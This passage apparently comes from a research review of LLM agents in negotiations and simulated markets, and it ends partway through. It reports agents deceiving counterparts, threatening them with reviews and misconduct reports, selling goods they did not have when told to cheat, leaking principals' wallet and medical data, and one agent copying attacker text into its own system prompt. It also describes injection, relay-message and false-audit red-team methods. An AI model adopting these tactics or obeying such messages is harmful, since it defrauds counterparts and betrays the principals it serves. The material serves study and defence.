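The overall winner, "NegoMate", instead had a prompt that made the model prepare thoroughly by writing an analysis before it bargained. In it, the model ranked its objectives, estimated each term's value, set a point at which to walk away, guessed the counterpart's priorities, and planned its concessions. The prompt also told the model to keep this analysis from its counterpart.

NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in combined value. In a published transcript of a chair sale, it planned to go no lower than $100 and sold at that price to a buyer that had opened at $80. It got $60 of the two sides' combined gain of $80 without tricking the buyer into revealing anything.

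The organisers' ranking gave credit for the counterpart's satisfaction as well as for value claimed, so NegoMate's overall win does not prove that preparation gets a better price than injection. A principal who cared only about price might have preferred Inject+Voss, which ranked near the top on value claimed.

NegoMate's advantage may also have depended on the model it used. GPT-4o-mini normally answers without working through a problem first, so a prompt that makes it plan adds a step it would otherwise skip. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to. *PieArena* (2026), which tested models on business-school negotiations, found that added structure for reasoning about both sides' intentions helped weaker models a lot but the best models much less. GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in these negotiations.

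*PieArena* also found that models differ in how often they deceive, how accurately they calculate and how well they follow instructions, even when their deals look similar. In the MIT tournament, the same model played both sides of every negotiation. A warm prompt might win fewer extra deals against a model that ignores tone, and Inject+Voss would lose its main advantage against one that keeps its offers private.

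## Simulated markets with dishonest participants

Entrants in the MIT tournament chose their own tricks, so nobody controlled which tricks an agent faced or how often. Researchers who want to measure a failure rate usually build their own market. They set every agent's goals and budget, make some participants dishonest, and record where the money goes. Ideally, they also run the same market with only honest participants to measure how much the agents would have lost anyway.

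*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this method, in which six agents negotiated five issues about a project such as a new airport. Each agent had secret scores for the 720 possible deals and a minimum score it would accept. When all six ran on GPT-4 and aimed for compromise, 81% of games ended in a deal that at least five parties could accept. The researchers then told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. Agreement fell to 63% when the saboteur picked its own victim and to 58% when the researchers named one, and the named victim scored lower in the final deal. Each figure comes from about 20 games, so chance could explain much of the drop. Agreement fell to 27% when the agent that led the talks and wrote the final proposal was greedy but not trying to sabotage them.

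### Restaurants that plant text

Bansal and colleagues simulated a whole market rather than a single negotiation, with one version for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors. A shopper's agent receives a request for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. It searches, reads the names and descriptions of matching businesses, messages the ones it chooses, and accepts an order proposal by paying for it.

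If a purchase includes every item and extra, the shopper gains twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything is missing, the shopper loses the whole price.

In the manipulation tests, a dishonest business put the manipulative text in its own description, where shoppers' agents could read it before any conversation began. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five others. One invented awards and certificates, one invented reviews and customer numbers, and one warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two contained the weak and strong injections, which were forged system notices. The researchers counted the payments each business received, out of a possible three per run.

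| Shopper's model | Awards, reviews and warnings | Injections | First proposal accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | 60% (contractors) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some payments | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | Some payments diverted | Often all payments diverted | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Awards and reviews diverted payments | Often all payments diverted | 80% |
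| Qwen3-4B | Awards and reviews diverted payments | Often all payments diverted | 100% |

A single planted notice could divert every payment by shoppers using GPT-4o or either of the two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in between, and its average dropped to 1.6 payments out of 3 with the strong injection in the restaurant market.

The experiment does not show what protected the stronger models. Their developers may have trained them to ignore planted instructions, though that training might fail against a new kind of injection. Or the models may have been better at noticing that a mention of the FBI is out of place in a restaurant's description, in which case a more plausible story might still fool them.

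The description "nearly immune" is also based on a small sample. Each of the five runs had three possible payments, which gives 15 for each tactic in each market, or 60 for both injections across both markets. No failures in 60 payments would be good evidence against a failure rate above 5%, but a model that failed 1% of the time would still have a better than even chance of that result.

The injections were also fixed. Every model faced the same text, and nobody rewrote it after a failure, as a real attacker could.

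A model that makes few payments to the manipulator is not always resisting manipulation. Qwen3-14B paid very little to both dishonest and honest restaurants. It often stopped before paying, and it sometimes criticised its own mistakes while making them.

### Winning by replying first

Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the planted notices but still accepted the first proposal it received 93.3% of the time. Across all the models and both markets, the first proposal was accepted 60–100% of the time, and in many cases the third was almost never accepted. A dishonest business could therefore profit by quickly sending a poor offer, even if the model resists prompt injection.

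How much taking the first offer harms a shopper is less clear. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether a business's place in the search results mattered. If the proposal test also used identical businesses, taking the first offer did no harm there, though the agent could not have known this without waiting for the other offers.

Other results from the same market suggest that the habit can reduce shoppers' gains. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, shoppers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive bad proposals early, and accept one of them. Longer lists may also confuse the models.

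### Stories drawn from Wikipedia

People devised all of these tactics, and they tend to think of tricks that work on people. Huang and colleagues looked for stranger ones by giving a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asking it to turn each into about 12 bargaining strategies, or roughly 30,000 in total. The model used an article on neural networks to write a strategy in which the buyer says its wallet is stuck on the flat part of a mathematical curve and cannot pay more than $3 a bean. It used the article on negotiation, which mentions hostage negotiators, to write one in which the buyer offers a ransom for the safe release of the beans.

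Each strategy became a prompt for a buyer's agent in the coffee-bean game, and a seller lost money if it accepted less than $4 a bean. The buyer always ran on the model that the researchers call GPT-5, which was GPT-5.1. When that model played itself for 1,000 rounds without the strategies, neither side ever lost money. With them, sellers lost money in the following shares of interactions:

| Seller's model | Interactions in which the seller lost money |
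|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

For GPT-5.1, the strategies probably made a difference. If the model had also lost money in 0.5% of ordinary rounds, the chance of 1,000 rounds without a loss would be less than 1%. The other two figures are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues report no ordinary rounds with Gemini or Qwen as the seller. Qwen3-4B is a very small model and might sometimes sell below $4 to a buyer who only haggles hard.

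The average also understates what a determined attacker could do. It covers thousands of strategies, most of which presumably fail every time against GPT-5.1. A buyer who had tested them in advance would use only the best ones. The success rate of the best strategy would be more useful to a defender, but the researchers do not report it.

### Why odd stories might work

Huang and colleagues say that sellers coped well with familiar tactics, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. The sellers held their price, made a counter-offer, or named the tactic in their reasoning. The researchers attribute the success of unfamiliar tactics to a gap in training. Models learn from text about tricks that fool people, from raters who judge what looks threatening to a person, and from testers who try attacks they can imagine. A story about rising seas and stranded beans resembles none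 of these, so a model trained to be helpful goes along with it.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the researchers give no loss rate for the familiar tactics. The odd strategies were also more varied. On Self-BLEU, a measure of how much a set of texts repeats its own phrases, the ordinary conversations scored 0.85 and those with strategies scored 0.47. A seller has fewer distinct chances to make a mistake in a thousand similar conversations than in a thousand varied ones. A fairer comparison would use thousands of equally varied strategies based on ordinary haggling, with the same sequence of prices. If the odd strategies still caused more losses, variety would not explain the difference.

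The stories also differ in whether believing them would justify selling a bean for less than the $4 it is worth to the seller. A seller who believed that the buyer could not pay more than $3 should still refuse. But another strategy announces a climate crisis that will make the beans worthless, and a seller who believed this would be right to sell at $2. If losses came mainly from stories like the climate crisis, the sellers would have been deceived about what their beans were worth. Losses from stories about the buyer's budget would suggest that the sellers had been distracted from their own limit. In that case, a program that blocked any sale below $4 would prevent the losses.

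Huang and colleagues did not test any defences. They warn that a list of forbidden tricks will miss the ones its writer did not think of, and suggest using generated strategies to find weaknesses before attackers do.

### When the principal is dishonest

In both of these markets the agent under test was the potential victim. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents would cheat others when their own principals told them to. It simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that bought and sold goods for 30 days. Each market ran on a different model. The researchers then copied each market, switched 20 agents in the copy to one of five tested models, and continued for seven more days. They did this with every tested model under three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

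The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. A second version added deadlines for completing several sales and purchases. A third version told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not have or overstating the condition of goods they did have.

The table shows how many of the tested sellers' deals the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

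| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition on 2 listings before it was told to cheat and on 677 afterward. GPT-5.5's count went from 4 to 3. The cheating instructions came after the ordinary ones, which still told agents to be truthful, so the models may differ mainly in which of the two conflicting instructions they followed. An agent can therefore fail here by obeying instructions, whereas in the other markets a good agent follows its principal and ignores its counterpart.

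The 15.4% under ordinary instructions is in some ways more worrying, because nobody asked for this behaviour. It seems to come mostly from selling the same item twice. All five models did this, and adding deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107. The platform contributed by not reserving an item once its seller had accepted an offer. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because people on real marketplaces often arrange sales by message.

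The platform recorded 86% of agreed deals as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% under instructions to cheat, so looking only at completed sales would have missed the cheating. Average earnings per tested agent rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of goods the sellers never had.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated the results as if every inspection before payment had revealed the item's true quality and every buyer had then refused a bad item. Weekly earnings would have been $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat, a difference of only $0.53. No agent faced such an inspection in the simulation. The simulator's inspection tool returned the quality stored with the listing instead of checking the item, and 16,357 of 16,396 results fell within the range the seller had advertised, so buyers could hardly have used it to catch a cheat.

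Evidence on how buyers would use a working inspection tool is limited. In 38 deals under the instructions to cheat, the inspection happened to show a quality below the advertised range. Buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six. A working inspection might stop many bad sales, though probably fewer than the recalculation assumes.

The researchers caution that their figures are not estimates of fraud on a live platform. They ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so their error margins reflect differences between the 20 agents but not how much the results might vary if the same week were simulated again.

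### A deposit that makes lying costly

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard inside the market. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers decided whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

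| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 |

In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a warrant to a product, staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received something worse could challenge the claim for $1. If the challenge succeeded, the buyer received the seller's $8. If buyers challenge a proportion p of false claims, a seller who lies under a warrant earns on average

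6 − 8p

This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale whenever p is above 25%. Since a successful challenge leaves the buyer $7 better off, a sensible buyer should challenge every time, and the seller would lose $2.

With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 low-quality products were sold as high-quality per run, or about 13% of all sales. With both ratings and warrants, the average was 14.0, or about 3%. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485. The number of false sales varied widely between runs, and there were only five runs of each version.

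The penalty may not have caused the improvement. Warrants were optional and every product sold, with or without one, so a seller interested only in profit could have lied without offering a warrant and kept the full $6. The prompts in the second market also included a long explanation of what happens to sellers who mislead buyers, and this alone may have made the agents more honest. Offering a warrant with no money at stake would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the explanation.

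The sellers' instructions said that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and showed how much profit a false claim would bring. This casts doubt on Lei and colleagues' conclusion that agents "autonomously exploit" the weaknesses of ratings. With ratings alone, lying was always the most profitable choice, so the more surprising result is that only about 13% of sales involved a false claim.

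Some of the evidence for exploitation comes from hypothetical questions with two possible answers. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to switch to low-quality goods to maximise profit. The other answer was to "remain honest", but the question did not specify whether sellers who switched would advertise the low-quality goods honestly. Sellers were also told that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whatever their actual record, and asked whether they would take a new identity. On average, 63% said yes.

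The warrant was less effective in one of three tests of financial pressure. When a message in the sellers' shared channel reported rising platform fees, there were no false sales with warrants. When it described an urgent debt, there were 1.0 on average. After news of a price war, the average was 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without. All of these figures are far below the 45.8 in the market without pressure, but the difference may not be due to pressure, because sellers could talk to one another only in the pressure tests.

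A warrant also needs a fact that someone can check after the sale, so it could protect a buyer against a false claim of quality but not a seller tricked into revealing its minimum price.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies counted different things, so combining these figures into a general rate at which agents fail in dishonest markets would be meaningless.

| Study | Dishonest party | What counted as a failure | Result |
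|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Business with a planted notice | A payment to that business | From almost none to all payments |
| Huang and colleagues | Buyer with an odd story | A sale below the seller's limit | 0.2–17.1% of interactions |
| Wang and colleagues | Seller told to cheat | A completed sale of a missing or overstated item | 16.2–55.5% of agreed deals |
| Lei and colleagues | Seller free to lie | Low quality sold as high | About 13% of sales with ratings, 3% with warrants |
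| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Saboteur in a group | No acceptable final deal | 37–42% of games |

The same model can be exploited at very different rates in different markets. Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to a restaurant with a planted notice but lost money in only 17.1% of coffee-bean games. This is partly because the restaurant figure is for one notice written to take over the agent, while the coffee-bean figure is an average over thousands of stories, many of which were presumably ineffective.

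The payoffs also differ. A bean seller can compare any offer with $4, but a shopper's agent has no similar figure for identifying a dishonest restaurant. Paying a dishonest restaurant is not necessarily a loss, since the shopper may still get the right meal at a fair price. The coffee-bean measure can instead understate losses, because it does not count bad deals just above $4.

The 55.5% for GPT-5.4 is how often that model's sellers completed bad sales when told to cheat. It doesn't measure vulnerability, because a model that readily cheats others could still be hard to cheat. Averaging it with the 0.5% for GPT-5.1 would mix two different behaviours, committing fraud and responding to it as a victim.

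Comparisons within one market are more reliable, because every model faces the same attack and the same payoffs. But a ranking from one market may not hold in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 against planted notices and slightly better than GPT-5.1 against odd stories, and neither study tested all three models. To compare the two kinds of attack, researchers would have to run the same models in both markets and measure how much of the principal's gain from an honest run is lost under each attack.

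## Randomised experiments on threats between agents

Smith and colleagues made this kind of comparison within a single negotiation, running the same models under persuasion, deception and coercion. They chose the tactic for each run, so a model's preference for one tactic could not distort the comparison. Their results bear on how willing an agent is to threaten and how readily it yields to threats, and a model can have either property without the other.

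### A meeting with one fair slot

Two assistants arrange a one-hour meeting for two equally senior team leads in the same organisation. Each assistant sees only its own principal's calendar, which has eight hourly slots. One slot is the principal's preferred time, one to four others are free and acceptable, and the rest are undesirable because they clash with existing appointments.

The researchers wrote 50 pairs of calendars. In each pair, one side's preferred slot would disrupt the other's work, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. In one example, the first principal wants 11:00, when the second is preparing for a supplier audit. The second wants 13:00, when the first has to decide whether to launch a campaign. Both are free at 09:00.

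Each agent places a hold on a slot and can see the other's hold. Once the holds match, the software books the meeting. If the holds still differ after 12 messages, there is no meeting. Neither agent knows about this limit.

Six models played the first agent: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The second agent, the target, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini or Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The target's instructions never changed, while the first agent received one of four sets:

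- **Baseline:** ask for the preferred slot and represent the principal's preferences accurately, as the target also had to do.
- **Persuasion:** get the preferred slot, give it up only for a good reason, and invent nothing.
- **Deception:** the same, but with permission to say things that are untrue.
- **Coercion:** use pressure and invent nothing, but never concede, suggest another slot or argue about the merits.

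The coercing agent also had two tools. One added a review of the target's principal to that person's permanent record, where their managers could see it. The other reported the target agent for misconduct, which could lead to its suspension. The target received a notice whenever the coercing agent used either tool.

### Why coercion gained so little

The first agent scored 1 for its principal's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Each set of instructions had roughly 2,000 runs. The table's last column applies the same scale to the target's principal, assuming the acceptable slots were acceptable to both sides.

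| Instructions | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | First agent's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.511 | about 0.48 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 | about 0.14 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 | about 0.08 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 | about 0.01 |

Coercing agents got their preferred slot 20 times as often as baseline agents, but their average score was only 0.033 higher. It comes to

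0.535 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.544

The baseline agents almost always settled on the compromise, which is worth half a point. Winning the preferred slot is worth half a point more than the compromise, and ending without a meeting is worth half a point less. Agents using coercion won the preferred slot in 53.5% of runs and ended without a meeting in 44.7%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Agents using deception did much better because they won the preferred slot more often and ended without a meeting less often.

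The target's principal lost far more than the coercing side gained. The target's score fell from about 0.48 at baseline to almost zero under coercion, because nearly every run ended either without a meeting or with one in a slot that was bad for its principal. These scores exclude any damage from a bad review. A tactic can therefore seriously harm the other side even when it barely helps the agent using it.

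Counting only the runs that ended in a meeting would have made coercion look like the best tactic. In those runs, coercing agents got their preferred slot 97% of the time, compared with 81% for deceptive agents and 56% for persuasive ones.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for models of the GPT-4 generation. The paper reported that agents told to be hostile or to sound desperate could win substantially more often. This is some of the early evidence in favour of aggressive bargaining, but it is weakened by how wins were counted. A win meant ending up with more than the other agent, and the win rate ignored games that ended without a trade.

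They also reported average payoffs, which do count failed talks. Pretending to be desperate raised these payoffs by 20% against GPT-4. In one game they printed, two agents had to divide $100 and would both get nothing if they failed to agree. The first agent offered $50. The second, whose prompt described it as "cunning and sly", mocked the offer, and the first raised it to $60.

The rude agent threatened only the loss of the deal, so the game shows how GPT-4-era models responded to hostility but provides little evidence about coercion. As in the MIT tournament, the prompts may have changed the agents' offers as well as their tone. A buyer playing the cunning character opened at 10 for an object that cost the seller 40 to make, and a low opening offer can bring the price down even without insults.

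### The target mattered more than the tactic

Coercion produced a small gain on average, with large gains against two of the targets and a large loss against the third. Gemma gave up the preferred slot in 79% of coercion runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13%, and another 83% of its runs ended without a meeting.

The next table shows how much the coercion instructions changed the first agent's score for each pair of models. Most pairs scored close to 0.5 at baseline, so the largest possible change is usually about half a point in either direction. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance, given how many pairs the researchers tested.

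| Coercing agent | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.13* | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12* |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Gemini and Grok scored zero in every run against Claude, while Kimi succeeded against Gemma almost every time. An average over all 18 pairs therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers included. If Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini had been the only targets, coercion would have looked very effective.

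Claude also resisted persuasion, giving up the preferred slot in only 1% of persuasion runs, less often than under coercion. It offered a slot that suited both sides in 94% of those runs, but the first agent usually held out for its favourite, and 62% ended without a meeting. Deception worked better. When the first agent lied about the facts Claude was weighing, it won the preferred slot in 53% of runs. False claims were also more effective than threats in the study's other settings, where one agent sought another's approval for flawed work. Targets there usually recognised threats and disregarded them.

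Claude's firmness also had a downside, because a target that refuses a bad slot and ends up with no meeting scores zero, the same as a target that gives in. Whether refusing was the better choice depends on factors the scale doesn't measure, such as how badly the two principals needed to meet and how much a bad review would hurt.

### Were the threats responsible?

The coercion instructions told the agent to apply pressure and also forbade it to move from its preferred slot. An agent that never moves may get its way without threatening anyone, much as a stubborn agent can pull a group's opinion towards its own.

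The Claude models provide the clearest evidence for this. Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of its 2,221 coercion runs in the study, and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All of these runs were in the scheduling task, where they made up about 4% of Opus's runs and 1% of Sonnet's. Yet both models gained about as much against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini as the models that did threaten. Nearly all of that gain must have come from something other than threats, and the ban on conceding is the obvious candidate.

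Across all six models, only about 43% of the coercion runs contained a threat. Runs without a threat beat the baseline by at least as much as runs with one, so Smith and colleagues do not attribute the overall gain to threats. Runs with a threat and no false claims scored 0.06 to 0.12 below the baseline on average, depending on the sample. Gemini and Grok had the most runs of this kind and the worst results in the table.

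Agents may threaten mainly after a target has refused. The refusal would then explain both the threat and the poor result, so the association between them does not establish that threats backfire. This problem is worst for escalation, defined as an agent using its punitive tools on at least two turns. Runs with escalation scored 0.40 below the baseline, but an agent whose target gives in at once has no reason to punish it a second time.

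The persuasion runs give a rough estimate of how often firmness works without threats. Against GPT-5.4 mini, the persuading agents stuck to their preferred slot throughout in 81% of runs and got that slot in 62% of runs. If all of those successes came when the agent held firm, firmness without threats succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with an equivalent figure of 74% for coercion. For Gemma, the figures are 67% without threats and 80% with them, which leaves more room for an effect of the threats. Only the persuading agents could argue their case, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of threats either.

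The tools may also have been poorly suited to coercion. The first agent could not withdraw a review once it had filed it, so a target that had already received one gained nothing by yielding unless it expected something worse. Filing the review might have made the next threat more believable, but the agent could no longer threaten to file that review.

A configuration mistake also limited the coercion runs to 8 messages instead of 12, and every run without a deal ended at that limit. These runs already had the lowest possible score, so more time could only have raised the average. If a quarter of them had ended at the preferred slot within the next four messages, coercion would have scored about 0.66 instead of 0.54. The 44.7% failure rate is therefore an upper limit, and the small average gain is a lower limit for these instructions.

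Deception has a milder version of the same problem. The persuasion and deception prompts set the same goal and both told the agent to hold its slot, so the rise from 36.3% with persuasion to 69.7% with deception is good evidence that permission to lie helps. But graders found a false statement in only 67% of the deception runs, and the other runs did about as well. The graders counted only statements that the calendars and other records contradicted, so they may have missed lies that the records couldn't disprove.

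### Which models are willing to threaten

If the Claude models threatened in only a few percent of their scheduling runs, the other four models must have threatened in about two thirds of theirs. All six had the same tools and the same instructions to coerce, so the gap reflects how the models respond to such instructions, not how often any of them would threaten without being told to.

These rates depend on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which judged whether each transcript contained a threat. Human readers agreed with its judgments about threats 82% of the time in a sample of the study's conversations. That is accurate enough to establish a gap between 4% and two thirds, but not a small difference between two models.

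Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the coercing agent and the target, and it rarely threatened or yielded. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini often yielded, but they never played the coercing agent, so this study doesn't show whether they would also threaten readily. Testing every model in both roles would show whether models that yield more often also tend to threaten more often.

A model that refuses to make threats in one setting may make them freely in another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

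Claude Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further in 64% of its games, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini. All three models signalled with nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the two Claude models in the scheduling study, which may explain part of the contrast between the studies. The nuclear game also offered threats as normal moves for a head of state, in a world where nobody could really be hurt. Threatening a colleague with a bad review looks more like something an assistant might do at work, and a developer has more reason to train against it.

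Deadlines also mattered. In its four open-ended games against the other models, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear signalling and lost every time. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its escalation typically peaked at strategic nuclear threats. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not be the whole explanation. Still, a test without a deadline could badly underestimate how far a model will escalate as a negotiation is about to end.

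### Refusing to back down

The models in the nuclear game seldom yielded. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of actual uses of nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose one in any of the 21 games, so models de-escalated only by choosing less violent actions.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The 25% figure is weak evidence for this because there is no matching figure for how often the other side de-escalated after ordinary military moves. If that figure were 10%, nuclear threats would have made retreat more likely. The models also chose when to threaten, probably most often in crises that were already getting worse. An experimenter could remove that problem by assigning threats at random, replacing the move one side had chosen.

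It is more striking that no model made any concession. Payne suggests that training might let models learn to escalate but not to surrender. The game's design offers a simpler explanation. Some storylines warned that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. In the scheduling task, by contrast, most agents accepted the compromise when their instructions allowed it.

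The nuclear games also show that ignoring threats is not always safe, because a target that learns to discount empty threats can be unprepared for the first real one. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took, and Gemini noticed the pattern. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 again announced an escalation and took a much milder action. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

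### When yielding is a mistake

Giving in to a threat sometimes serves the principal, so these yielding rates are not error rates. In their work on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues use a default prompt that instructs the model to give in to severe, credible threats and to ignore bluffs and trivial threats. A model that always or never yields would fail by that standard.

The scheduling study can't be scored this way because it didn't specify how much a review would harm the target's principal, or how likely the first agent was to file one. The two tools also harm different parties. An agent that gives up its principal's busiest hour to protect the principal's career may be acting loyally. If it does so to avoid its own suspension, it is putting itself ahead of its principal, unless the suspension would leave the principal without help. Every coercing agent had both tools, so the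 results don't show which motive led the targets to give in.

A target must also be able to tell a threat from an offer. It can ask whether refusing would leave it worse off, but the answer is not always immediately clear. "Take 11:00 and I'll give your boss a good review" is a threat if the boss was going to get a good review anyway, and an offer otherwise. An agent that confuses the two might reject a fair trade or reward a blackmailer.

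Karbing, Torr and Hammond take up this problem in a forthcoming 2026 paper, *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*. According to Smith and colleagues, it studies how agents reason about threats and offers, but not how effectively they can use them. It therefore concerns the targets of threats and offers. The scheduling study shows what those agents did, but little about why they did it.

A better test of susceptibility would use a scripted first agent that holds the same slot in every run and sends the same messages, apart from one sentence. Researchers could omit that sentence or use it to threaten the target's principal, threaten the target itself, or make an absurd threat that nobody could carry out. They could also vary the stated harm and the first agent's record of following through. A target that weighs its principal's interests should yield more often as a threat to the principal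 becomes more serious and more believable, but no more often to the absurd threat than when there is no threat. A target that only tends to avoid conflict might yield to all the threats at similar rates.

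## Live agent networks and reported incidents

In most experiments, agents meet once and have nothing real to lose. A deployed agent may deal with the same counterparts for weeks, hold its principal's money, and receive messages from strangers. Most of what is known about such agents comes from attacks that researchers staged on live systems with the owners' permission. Real attacks are fewer and less well documented, but they show that someone was able and motivated to carry them out.

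### One message through six agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes staged attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents could post in a forum, send private messages, transfer money and trade goods. By the time of the tests, they had interacted for weeks and had reputations based on one another's votes.

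In one test, the attackers sent a single message, presented as a relay game, to one agent. It asked the agent to send back its principal's private wallet data and forward the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The agents made over 100 model calls, which were charged to their principals. The platform had more than 100 agents, but the message reached only these six.

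The message worked as prompt injection without a forged system notice or any claim to authority. The researchers do not report how many other messages they tried first or which models the six agents used, so the six-out-of-six result cannot be used to estimate how often attacks of this kind succeed.

In another test, attackers obtained secrets without contacting the agent that held them. They told a go-between agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the target disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. A negotiating agent could leak its reservation price in the same way. Even if it was instructed not to tell the buyer its minimum price, it might tell a third agent that seems unconnected to the sale.

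### A smear and a false audit

The attackers also got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Other agents invented supporting details. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

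There is no figure for how many comments an ordinary post attracts, so it is hard to tell how unusual this was. Agents that run every few minutes might comment heavily on any prominent post. Posting a harmless claim with the same initial promotion would show how much of the response was due to the accusation.

Microsoft Research did not test threats, but nothing on this platform linked the smear to the attackers, so carrying out a threat to publish a similar smear might cost almost nothing. In the coffee-bean game, the buyer threatened to publish invented reports, and publishing was assumed to cost it $20. At that cost, threatening was profitable if the seller yielded more than 43% of the time. At zero cost, the threshold would fall to 20%.

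In a further test, the attackers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told the target about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. One target received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging privately and a summary of each conversation. Another target added the attackers' text to its own system prompt, where the text could affect everything the target did afterwards.

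In Kumarappan and Mujoo's quiz experiment, a small model was swayed by a claim that several models agreed. Here, the false agreement misled agents that were trying to be careful, because anyone they asked for confirmation was part of the attack. Many agents complied and some refused, one on the grounds that "a chorus is not a credential". The researchers give no counts.

### Early signs of resistance

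A few agents became more cautious during the tests. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Microsoft Research interprets this as a norm spreading through the network. The shared wording supports this interpretation, but the agents might have refused anyway after seeing similar attacks, and only borrowed the manifesto's language to explain why. A cleaner test would be to restore the agents' memories to an earlier point, remove the manifesto from some copies of the forum, and repeat the attacks.

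Even if the manifesto did help, the way it spread is also a weakness, because an agent that adopts good rules from a popular post might adopt bad ones. The smear, too, became prominent because agents upvoted and repeated it.

### Planted rules and guilt

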